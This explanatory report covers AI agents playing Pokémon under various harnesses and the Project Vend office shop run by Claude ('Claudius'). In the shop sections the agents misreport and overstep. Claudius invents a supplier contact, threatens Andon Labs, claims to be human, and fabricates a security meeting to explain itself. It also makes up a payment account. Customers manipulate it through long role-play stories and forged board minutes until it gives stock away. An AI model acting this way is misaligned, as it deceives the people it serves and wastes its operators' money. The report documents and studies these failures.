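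The graphics also differed, because Zhang had updated Blue's to the style of the next generation of games. Luck mattered too, as when Gemini failed the Safari Zone because its bag had no room for an item it needed. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. For comparison, an average person finishes Red in about 26 hours.

### Three models on one harness

In the spring of 2025, an anonymous researcher compared models more directly by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on essentially the same harness. According to *Research Notes*, the researcher started from a basic harness that Hershey had published and made additions including coloured squares to show where the player could walk, labels that the model could place on the map, and a critic. Running a model cost about $30 per 2,000 steps, typically enough to choose a first Pokémon and get to the next town, so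 the comparison covers only the early game.

All three models were bad at identifying what was on the screen. In the first room, they walked confidently towards a bed or a plant, which they took for the staircase. They also mistook a laboratory assistant for Professor Oak, despite their knowledge that the player first meets Oak in the grass outside town. The models differed more in how they handled their mistakes.

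Of the three models, Claude was the worst at interpreting what was on the screen. When the researcher asked it to map a forest while its character stood in tall grass, it drew an almost solid block of trees. But it was the most likely to notice that something it had said earlier was nonsense.

Gemini's vision was somewhat better than Claude's, and it spotted Pokémon Centers and exit mats more consistently. It was also more likely than Claude to rely on a mistake in its own history when the screen plainly contradicted it. The researcher wasn't convinced that Gemini was the better player on equal terms, and suspected that its lead on the streams might be due to seeing one tree that Claude couldn't, though this was untested.

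o3 produced some of the best play and some of the worst. In one attempt it went straight to the staircase, which the researcher had never seen another model do. Then it got the position of the Poké Balls in the laboratory wrong by a couple of squares and spent hundreds of actions in the wrong spot. In another case it was convinced for 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, that it had found a Pokémon Center. Its memory for its own context was the best of the three, so its errors lasted longer too. This is context poisoning, and a stronger memory made it worse.

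The researcher doubted that o3 would ever escape some of these loops, and extra prompting didn't help. Yet o3 finished the whole game on its own stream, which used a heavier harness. Although this was only one run, it shows how much an assessment of a model can depend on the harness.

Even within one harness, conditions differed because the models needed different input formats. Claude worked well when the game data arrived as about seven separate pieces of text. Gemini didn't reliably register the screenshot unless the text was joined together and placed before it. o3 often failed to read the results of its tools, so the researcher moved the same information into a follow-up message. Without these changes, the test would have partly measured how well each model handled the format.

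*Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a later version with more help, including automatic travel to known squares and a map showing how many moves away each square was. The critic was instructed to trust data from the game's memory completely, its own knowledge of the game mostly, and its reading of the screen hardly at all. Printing "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored square also helped. Together, these changes helped only "somewhat", so adding components to a harness doesn't guarantee that the model will play well.

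### Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Zhang's later runs gave the model more responsibility for its own harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that he removed his hand-written helpers before Gemini played Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow. He replaced them with general tools that let Gemini run code, edit its notes and create its own helpers. Gemini finished the game on hard mode in August 2025, after around twenty attempts at the Elite Four, during which it repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its battle helper.

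These tools also created new ways to get stuck. Gemini once tried to fly to the Power Plant but kept overshooting in a menu. It deleted a tool it had written earlier, wrote a new one for this menu, and added a reminder to its notes to use the new tool and "trust its output". But its calls to the tool didn't follow the format the harness required. Gemini stayed in the same area for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours.

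In November 2025 Zhang used the same kind of harness to race Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal on the stream, as he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Of all the public runs, this race comes closest to changing only the model.

Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro, using about 60% fewer tokens. The biggest difference came in a lighthouse with pits in the floor, where both models got stuck. Gemini 3 Pro at first avoided the pits because they looked dangerous, but after running out of safer ideas it stepped into one, which was the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept repeating itself because of bad assumptions, and spent 16,403 turns before it obtained the Fog Badge. Earlier Claude models had also rarely taken a step just to test a belief, so Gemini 3 Pro itself seems to have improved on one of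 the weaknesses that had wasted the most time.

Gemini 3 Pro finished the game without losing an end-game battle. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* says it was at least twice and perhaps eight times as fast as its predecessor. That range is too wide to be very useful, and the early milestones are a firmer basis for comparison. Comparing elapsed times would be misleading because Google's servers were often overloaded for Gemini 3 Pro but rarely for the older model.

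The race was only one run of each model. But Zhang had developed his harness around Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it should have favoured the older model if it favoured either. The race was also expensive to repeat. A commenter on alphabetting's discussion thread about it estimated that Gemini 3 Pro's 1.88 billion tokens had cost $22,560. This is probably too high because it prices every token as output, whereas an agent that rereads its history at each step uses mostly input tokens, which are cheaper.

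### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and their colleagues set up the PokéAgent Challenge to replace such one-off races with a standard test. It began as a competition with more than 100 teams at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The results came out in March 2026, when the organisers turned the competition into a permanent benchmark.

In the battling track, agents fight each other on a simulator, with no exploration and with part of the opponent's team hidden. Even the older of the two main rule sets allows about 10^57 possible teams. The main rating comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which each agent has a strength s and agent A beats agent B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). The strengths are the values that best fit the full record of wins and losses.

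Language models did badly on this track. All the top places went to systems built on search or on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Time limits made the language models look worse than they were, because some ran out of time or switched to simpler methods when time was short. The organisers have since added a separate leaderboard with much longer limits.

They also compared 16 models' battling results with their scores on 49 other benchmarks and concluded that battling measures something "nearly orthogonal" to the rest. That seems overstated, because the closest benchmark had a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.77 with battling, though the average was only 0.45. With so few models, neither figure is very precise.

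The speedrunning track is closer to the livestreams. Agents play the opening of Pokémon Emerald (2004) up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. An agent's score is the share of milestones it reaches, and agents that finish are ranked by time. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning now adds to an agent's time.

Only six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model break the route into smaller goals and write a program for each, then trained small neural networks to imitate the programs and improve on them. Its agent took 40 minutes and 13 seconds. The best agent that relied on a language model throughout took an hour and 29 minutes, while average human players took an hour and 22 minutes. The fifth-place agent took just over two hours but used the fewest steps of any finisher, 649 compared with the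 winner's 1,608. Time and steps therefore give different rankings even under one set of rules.

To separate the harness from the model, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues describe each system by what it can see, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback, and any extra training. They then keep either the harness or the model fixed and vary the other. Of five models tested on the same harness, Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about two hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed every milestone, but its runs took from six hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes.

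With the same model, harness and stretch of game, one attempt took more than three times as long as another. That spread is a reason to be cautious about every result from a single run.

Changing the harness had an even larger effect. With no harness, the leading models made effectively no progress. When the harness was a general programming agent such as Claude Code, the same models lost track of where they were in the game and made false assumptions about what they had already done. The organisers concluded that a difference in performance between two models can't be attributed to raw ability alone. Using the same harness for both models gives a fair comparison on that harness, but another harness might suit the losing model better.

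The organisers are less fair to the earlier streams. Claude's first harness had a critic, and Zhang's page from June 2025 describes the copy of Gemini that critiqued play every 25 turns. Yet the organisers say that the Claude and Gemini projects, unlike their own system, gave the agent no explicit way to evaluate its own decisions.

### Newer models with less help

By 2026, Gemini models could make a lot of progress with a minimal harness. Karten, Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemini 3 on Pokémon Emerald, with a longer list of 31 milestones up to the third gym. The minimal harness provided the screen, a text map of the squares around the player, the buttons and a generic prompt, but no notes, helpers or route-finding.

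They compared this with a harness that improves itself during the run. At regular intervals, the same model reviews the recent history for loops, failed tool calls and stalled goals. It then edits its own prompt, helpers, skills and notes, and continues from the same point in the game.

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-improving harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% of milestones, $215 | 100%, $130 |
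| Gemini 3 Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 (best version) |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, similar or higher cost |

The figures are medians from 24-hour runs, with at least three runs per condition. The choice of model affected how far the agent got far more than the choice between these two harnesses. The better harness mainly cut costs for the strongest model, by about 40%, and made results worse for the weakest. A model has to be fairly good already to diagnose its own failures, and the extra machinery gives a weaker model more ways to make mistakes.

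These results seem to conflict with the same lead author's finding, two months earlier, that models without a harness made virtually no progress in Emerald. Even the minimal harness included a text map, which makes up for much of the models' poor vision and may explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro may also have been strong enough to manage with less help. Nobody has published the obvious test, which is to remove only the map.

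The weak-harness runs stopped at the third gym, so they aren't full wins. A hand-built harness still needed fewer button presses, though the self-improving harness made up most of the difference. The remaining difference came mainly from gyms with a lot of dialogue and from long battles.

GPT-5.5 took about 51 hours to finish Pokémon FireRed with a heavy harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about an hour less, reportedly using only the screen image. If Anthropic's account is right, this suggests that a heavy harness no longer saves a strong enough model much time on this game.

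### Is a heavy harness cheating?

The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* qualified the first win with the words "albeit with significant technical support". Critics went further, arguing that Zhang had added the crucial parts along the way, so the run was better evidence of his skill at building harnesses than of Gemini's skill at Pokémon. Some earlier results support them, including a hand-written program with no language model that finished Pokémon Red in under two hours in 2017. With enough engineering, then, completing the game shows nothing about language models.

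Zhang answered that people build a map in their heads as they play, and that models of the time couldn't do this on their own, so the text map only made up for a missing ability. Others defended him by pointing out that companies that use agents employ developers who notice where an agent fails and add special handling, much as Zhang did. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) adds that the harness is often the only thing a company can change, because it rents the model or can't afford to retrain it.

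*Self-Harness* (2026) gives good evidence that harnesses matter outside Pokémon too. Three models rewrote parts of their own harnesses, without any change to the models themselves. Success rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, across programming, command-line and app-based tasks.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) compares harnesses on eleven tasks based on computer games, such as solving Minesweeper. A better harness raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.72 to 0.82, and that of a weaker model from 0.45 to 0.74, which is about what Claude scored with the ordinary harness. The weaker model used nearly four times as many tokens with the better harness, while Claude used fewer.

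The practical defence is sound if the question is what a developer and a model can achieve together, but it doesn't show what the model could do on a task that nobody has prepared it for. Judging that requires knowing whether each form of help would still be useful in a game the developer had never seen. Notes and the ability to run code clearly would be. A map that fills in as the player explores probably would be too, at least in games with a similar view of the world. The boulder helper, which Gemini's first win on Blue partly depended on, would not be. The later wins on Yellow Legacy and Crystal are better evidence about the model, because by then Gemini had to build most of its specialised helpers itself.

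## The first office shop run by Claude, and its identity confusion

In March 2025, a few weeks after the first Pokémon stream began, Anthropic and Andon Labs put the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Unlike the scripted characters in Pokémon, the shop's customers could argue, plead and make things up. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes how Claude did parts of the job well, lost money, and for a time claimed to be human.

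### How the shop worked

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for checkout. Staff called the agent Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude.

Andon Labs had just published its simulated vending business and wanted to try a physical one. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say they expected vandalism in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, an existing customer, for space. They built the first version in about three days, mostly by removing the simulated parts from the simulation's code. They say they expected Claudius to study the sales figures and stock the best-selling snacks, and hadn't planned for customers to place orders.

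The prompt made Claudius the owner of a vending machine, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It started with $1,000 and had a name, an email address and a "home office" where it kept its stock. The machine held about 10 items per slot, and the storage space held about 30 of each product. One line of the prompt described Claudius as a digital agent that could pay people at Andon Labs an hourly fee for physical work and ask them questions for free.

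Claudius could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change the prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It decided what to stock and what to charge, and it was allowed to sell more than ordinary snacks.

People also did some of the shop's work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, so its messages to suppliers went to Andon Labs instead. Backlund said on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, that the shop's bank account was an entry in Andon Labs' database, which showed the agent what customers had paid. Claudius made the business decisions but never had to deal with a real bank or late deliveries.

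### Finding suppliers and refusing drugs

Claudius was good at finding unusual products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. It also acted on useful suggestions from customers. After one proposed taking orders in advance, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack.

Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to explain how to produce harmful substances and turned down requests for illegal goods, including methamphetamine, according to TIME, which had early access to the research.

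Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages, though one person got a free bag of chips by claiming to be poor and to have lost his food stamps. But when somebody built a story over ten or more messages, Claudius believed it every time, as far as Backlund could recall. A shopkeeper who talks to the same colleagues for weeks will have many conversations that long.

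### How the shop lost money

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before other costs, about two fifths of what the shop lost over the whole period.

Claudius kept track of its stock and reordered when supplies ran low, but it raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of Sumo Citrus mandarins from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

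Discounts were a more persistent problem. Employees talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, and others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that customers often succeeded by appealing to fairness, for example by complaining that a colleague had a code and they didn't. Claudius also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

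It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion it announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering discounts again.

The most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others joined in. Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost.

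Anthropic didn't publish the price of a cube, but suppose each one cost the shop $20. (The average can't have been more than $25 if Claudius bought all 40 with its starting money.) A customer asks for one, and Claudius immediately quotes $16. The customer mentions that a colleague got 25% off, so Claudius lowers the price to $12 and the shop loses $8. Thirty sales like this would lose $240, slightly more than the shop's total loss.

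In this example, either mistake alone would lose money. Without the discount, the shop would still lose $4. If Claudius had looked up the cost and charged a sensible $25, the discount would have reduced the price to $18.75, less than the shop paid.

Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder. It starts at about $1,000 and ends at just under $800, or around $770 in Inc.'s reading. The shop lost more than a fifth of its starting money in five weeks. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to the purchase of the cubes that Claudius later sold at a loss.

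### 31 March and 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied angrily and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

Describing the same quarrel to The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund said that Claudius wrote in formal business English, while he answered in very short messages because they were on Slack. Claudius complained that this was unprofessional and eventually declared that its agreement with Andon Labs was over.

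That night, still arguing, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, for the signing of the agreement.

Claudius was also talking to customers at the time, and Petersson said its claim to be human spread from the argument with Backlund into those conversations. On the morning of 1 April, it told customers it would deliver their orders in person. It told one employee that it was standing at the vending machine in a navy blue blazer and a red tie, and would be there until 10:30.

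Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Petersson remembered Claudius becoming defensive and insisting that it was a real person. Anthropic says Claudius was alarmed by the confusion and tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Since the email tool didn't send real emails, security presumably never got them.

According to Petersson, someone who was uncomfortable with all this then asked whether it was an April Fool's joke. Nobody had planned one, but Claudius used the idea to explain its behaviour. Its notes soon recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place, in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke for 1 April. Claudius gave employees this explanation, apologised, and went back to running the shop. Petersson said it had behaved strangely for more than 36 hours.

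In Anthropic's version, which doesn't mention the question, Claudius eventually realised what day it was. If Petersson is right, a person gave Claudius the idea that ended the episode, so the episode is weak evidence that an agent in this state can recover on its own.

Claudius began behaving normally again without finding its mistake. It had replaced one false story with another, which happened to include the fact that it was an AI. Its notes still described a meeting that hadn't happened.

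### Possible explanations

Anthropic writes that it doesn't understand what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

Claudius's role may have encouraged the identity confusion. The prompt gave it a business, a name and a home office, and in the text that models learn from, a shop owner with a home office is almost always a person. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, uses the blazer and tie as an example of an AI describing itself as human. According to the theory, which Anthropic sets out in a longer post, a language model works like an author who can write many characters, and the helpful assistant is one of them. An argument about contracts and professional manners might have led the model to write a human businessman instead.

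Experiments give this way of thinking some support. Anthropic prompted several other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to adopt a wide range of characters, and recorded the models' internal activity as they responded. The main difference between the characters was how closely they resembled the default assistant. So researchers can measure movement away from the assistant, at least in those models, but they didn't measure it in Claudius.

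Another possible cause is the amount of text in Claudius's context window. Anthropic presents the episode as an example of models' unpredictability in long contexts, and Andon Labs had seen models break down in its simulation when their context windows were full. But Petersson told Latent Space that the simulation used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives, so the amount stays constant once the window is full. If the shop inherited the sliding window along with the rest of the simulation's code, Claudius's window had probably been full for some time before 31 March.

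Claudius was also told it was using email when it was using Slack, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claudius discovered some of the experiment's deceptions. That could explain why it distrusted Andon Labs, and perhaps why it wrote to security, but not its claim about wearing a tie.

The three explanations don't easily account for when the episode began and ended. Claudius had presumably had the same role and disguised channels since mid-March, and it kept them for more than two weeks after it recovered, so other factors must have triggered the episode that day and ended it.

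Backlund explained this differently. He had noticed that Claudius would make something up and then try to justify it or talk its way out. Another time, it mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When employees asked it to invite the friend to speak at the office, Claudius replied that it had only chatted briefly with the friend and wouldn't feel comfortable asking.

Other models do this too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers the office machines the company had installed by that summer, describes an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When Petersson asked who made sure its prices were fair, the agent invented a pricing team. He asked for their names. The model's reasoning included a reminder not to fabricate real names, but it then chose four names for the team.

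The same thing may have happened to Claudius that night. To support its accusation that Andon Labs had broken an agreement, it described signing one in person, which implied that it had a body. Once these claims were in its history, a blazer was a fairly natural addition. This would be a case of context poisoning. That explanation fits the order of events better than the others do, but it doesn't explain where Sarah came from, and it is easy to fit a story to a single episode afterwards.

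Petersson made a similar guess about the recovery. Because Claudius changed back so abruptly, he suggested that the notes of the imaginary meeting might have been exactly the right text to cancel the effect of everything before them. He added that he wasn't an expert on this.

Anthropic reports no test of any of these explanations. A test could start from the saved history of 31 March and run the next day many times, changing one detail at a time, such as removing Sarah, making Backlund's messages polite, or calling Claudius a program instead of an owner. If Claudius usually claimed to wear a blazer with the original text but not with one of the changes, that would suggest the changed detail was a cause. This would be much cheaper than running the shop for another month, though somebody would have to simulate the customers' replies.

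### Would better tools and prompts have been enough?

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. But it thought most of the failures had clear remedies, and that many were "very likely" due to the harness, which needed more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use. It suggested better search, software to track customers, and regular reflection on how the business was doing. In the longer term, a developer could train a model to run businesses by rewarding good decisions. Anthropic also suspected Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. It said AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

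Some of the record supports this. Andon Labs had built the harness in three days for a snack machine, and customers used it to order specialty metals. A line in the prompt with the correct Venmo details might well have kept Claude from inventing an account. It would have been harder for Claude to sell the cubes at a loss if it had always seen each item's cost next to its price, which Anthropic later arranged.

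Other mistakes are harder to blame on the tools, because Claudius had the information it needed, or could easily have got it, and didn't act on it. It used web search well to find Chocomel but didn't look up the cubes before quoting a price. The customer who wanted Irn-Bru said what they would pay, and Claudius could have found the cost with one search. Another customer explained the problem with the Coke Zero, and Claudius still did nothing.

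Petersson and Backlund saw the same thing with money in their office shops. An agent with about $1,600 tried to buy five items at about $500 each, and the tool correctly returned an error because it didn't have enough money. The agent treated the limit as an amount to spend and bought three, leaving itself with roughly $100.

The discounts seem to come more from the model's training than from its tools. Petersson told Latent Space that they had wanted an entrepreneur, who would respond to a request for an unusual product by waiting to see whether five other people wanted it too, but they got an assistant that fetched whatever anyone asked for. An assistant would also find it easier to refuse a request for methamphetamine than one for a discount, because selling drugs is plainly harmful and a discount makes the customer happy.

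A stronger prompt could partly counteract this, but Andon Labs found that its agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, but the reminders came from employees or friendly customers. By August 2025 the company had seven machines, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales, and had tried six models. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff intervened regularly. This was a hard test because the customers were still mostly people at AI companies, many of whom tried to trick the agents every day.

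The same caution applies to the first shop. In *Project Vend*, Willison recalled that when he read about the set-up, he immediately wondered whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick the machine. Petersson thought an office full of AI researchers might be less realistic than the simulation, because ordinary customers wouldn't know that an AI was in charge. Backlund wasn't so sure, and expected people to mess with any agent they could chat to. His view seems closer to what a real business would face, since people will seek out a shop they know can be talked into selling below cost.

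The identity confusion is the hardest case for Anthropic's diagnosis, because the prompt had stated from the beginning that Claudius was a digital agent. Regular reminders or a cleared history might have ended the episode sooner, but without knowing the cause, nobody could say which change to the harness would prevent another one. Anthropic was less confident about this episode than about the business errors, and called for more research.

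Anthropic's optimism about pricing was better founded. In its December report on the shop's second phase, it listed forced checks of prices and delivery times among the most effective changes, though the agent was still eager to please. A forced check makes the agent use a tool it might otherwise ignore, so it can prevent a bad quote without improving the model's business judgment.

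## The office shop's second phase and the customers who tricked it

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the office shop open after its first spring, when Claudius lost about a fifth of its money and spent more than a day claiming to be human. In December 2025 Anthropic published a report on phase two. By then the shop, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", had mostly stopped losing money, but customers could still trick Claudius. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal had just talked another Claudius into giving away nearly all its stock.

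### A better shop, for several possible reasons

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a chief executive and a merchandise designer |
| Cost of each item | Claudius had to check | Always visible in the stock records |
| Customer records | Claudius's own notes | Software that tracks customers, suppliers and orders |
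| Product research | Web search | Web search and a browser to check prices and delivery times |
| Payment | At the checkout or by Venmo | Also by payment link, before Claudius places the order |
| Sites | One fridge in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, plus New York and London |

Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers directly, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic hadn't trained the new models as shopkeepers or added any defences against manipulation.

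Andon Labs also changed how Claudius handled messages. A single agent might have ten Slack conversations open and have to switch between them whenever someone wrote. Backlund told Latent Space that the company split Claudius into parallel branches, each with the history of its own conversation. The branches share some memory, so Claudius still seems like one shopkeeper to customers.

Anthropic charted the profits of all the sites together, and weeks with a negative margin had largely disappeared by the later part of the phase. Claudius had become much better at finding products, setting profitable prices and completing sales, provided the customer was honest. But the combined chart can't show whether each machine was profitable, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits account for the cost of running the models or the hours people spent stocking shelves. Anthropic joked that the business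 couldn't yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items. The news site Observer reported in May 2026 that the business eventually became profitable.

Anthropic lists requiring Claudius to follow procedures among the changes that helped most. In phase one, Claudius answered requests immediately with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. The new prompt required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which checklists preserve what an organisation has learned. Checklists may be more useful to an agent than to a person, because a rule in the prompt is there at every step, while a lesson from last week may have been left out of a summary.

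Nobody can tell from the shop's record how much the procedures contributed. Over the same months, Anthropic replaced the model, rewrote the prompts, added tools and opened new sites, and it says there was no clean break between the phases. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for discounts, which would have raised margins even if Claudius had not improved. With machines in three cities, Anthropic could have introduced the procedures in one office at a time and compared the margins week by week. The comparison would have been imperfect because the offices have different customers, but it would have kept the model constant.

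The merchandise agent, Clothius, was another success. It designed T-shirts, hats and a popular Anthropic stress ball, and many of its products made a decent profit. It also made money on some tungsten cubes, which had caused the worst losses in phase one. Selling them profitably became much easier when Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself, so some of the improvement had little to do with an agent's judgment.

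### A chief executive built from the same model

Claudius's new manager was an agent called Seymour Cash. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius hadn't been putting money first, so Andon Labs prompted a second agent to prioritize profit above everything else. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel.

Cash sounded like a chief executive. In one message it praised Claudius for taking in $408.75, banned margins under 50%, and told it to "Build the empire." It also miscalculated how far the shop was from its $15,000 quarterly target by about $64.

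After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. A large fall in discounts can therefore leave a shop worse off. In an invented example where every item costs $10, the shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds before Cash, at a cost of $300. Afterwards it gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, and the cost rises to $340. An online summary of Anthropic's video about the project credits Cash with the recovery, but the company's written report suggests that the shop may have made money despite Cash, its chief executive.

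Cash was supposed to be strict, but it approved nearly 90% of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer. It rejected more than a hundred and approved about eight times as many. According to Backlund, the two agents' views grew closer the longer they talked. Cash would start by defending the margins, then agree to an exception after Claudius explained that a particular customer was in a difficult situation.

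On some mornings, staff found that the two agents had been talking all night. The conversation would drift from sales to "eternal transcendence", and in one case Cash celebrated nearly 13 hours of work that had produced $527 and an "infinite pipeline". When Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by meaning, one cluster consisted of religious and existential talk. More forceful prompting eventually solved the problem. Petersson guessed that both agents had been trained as helpful assistants and fell back into that behavior after hours of conversation, when their context windows contained mostly each other's messages and little from the outside world.

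A supervisor is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the worker. If Claudius wrongly approves 30% of bad requests and an independent supervisor does the same, only 9% get past both of them. If the supervisor approves the same bad requests as Claudius, all 30% get through. Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which isn't surprising, since both ran on the same underlying model.

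A copy can still be useful as a reviewer. The critic on the Pokémon stream caught a loop that the player had missed, but it had the narrow job of checking notes. Cash had to weigh a customer's story against the shop's profits, and it got the story from Claudius, which already favored the customer. A copy can probably catch a lapse of memory or attention, but it's a poor check on a tendency both copies got from the same training. Clothius avoided this difficulty because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

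By 2026 a newer Sonnet model was running the shop, and the agents had divided the work more sensibly. Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with daily requests and needed less supervision over prices. They could also buy from Amazon themselves, which caused new trouble. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it, but Claudius was already checking out and didn't see the message until it had placed the order. Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions. Backlund said that Andon Labs had explored such arrangements too little to know which work best.

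### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Anthropic's staff were losing enthusiasm after months of testing Claudius, so the company offered it to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes the three weeks that followed, starting in mid-November. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no sensors or locks, so Claudius relied on Stern to record what was inside and on customers to pay for what they took. Claudius started with $1,000.

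The newsroom first got the phase one version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. While only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, Claudius said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and turned down a request for cigarettes. Stern then let nearly 70 journalists into the channel.

Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a 1962 Soviet vending machine in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero.

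Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It also told one employee that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her looking for it. The shop was by then more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. In this version a person had to approve each purchase, but that person was Stern, who was there to see what would happen. An ordinary owner would probably have stopped the PlayStation purchase, so Claudius's decision to buy it matters more than the size of the loss.

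After a week, the newsroom switched to the newer version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 by itself. It also put Seymour Cash in charge, who ended the free promotion. For a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests, and the new arrangement seemed to work.

Long came back with two forged documents. One was a PDF describing the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. The other was notes from a board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

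The chat log published by The Wall Street Journal shows that both agents at first recognised the forgery, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that they accepted the resolution without question. Claudius told Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like attempted fraud. Cash replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should take no orders based on the notes until then. But the agents kept discussing it until they talked themselves out of their doubts. Cash gave in, and everything was free again.

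Anthropic and Andon Labs said that Claudius might have gone wrong because its context window had filled up, making it harder to keep track of its goals and rules. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, added that this Claudius had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. The agents were right when they first saw the notes and wrong after a long discussion, which fits the context window explanation. But the two agents could also have worn each other down, as they did over discounts. Showing the same forged notes to a fresh Claudius and to one with a full context window would help to separate these explanations.

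Graham called the result enormous progress and said that earlier models would have done far worse. The newsroom's results don't clearly show this, because both versions ended up giving everything away. However, the newer version held out until somebody forged documents, and by then its customers had had a week of practice at tricking the shop.

### How the tricks worked

Many of the tricks relied on Claudius's eagerness to please. Anthropic's employees tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price, and persuaded it to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off. Long's Soviet story was a more ambitious trick of this kind. It gave Claudius an entertaining part to play and a customer who wouldn't stop asking, but no business reason to lower its prices. In the first office shop, too, long stories had worked better than short tricks.

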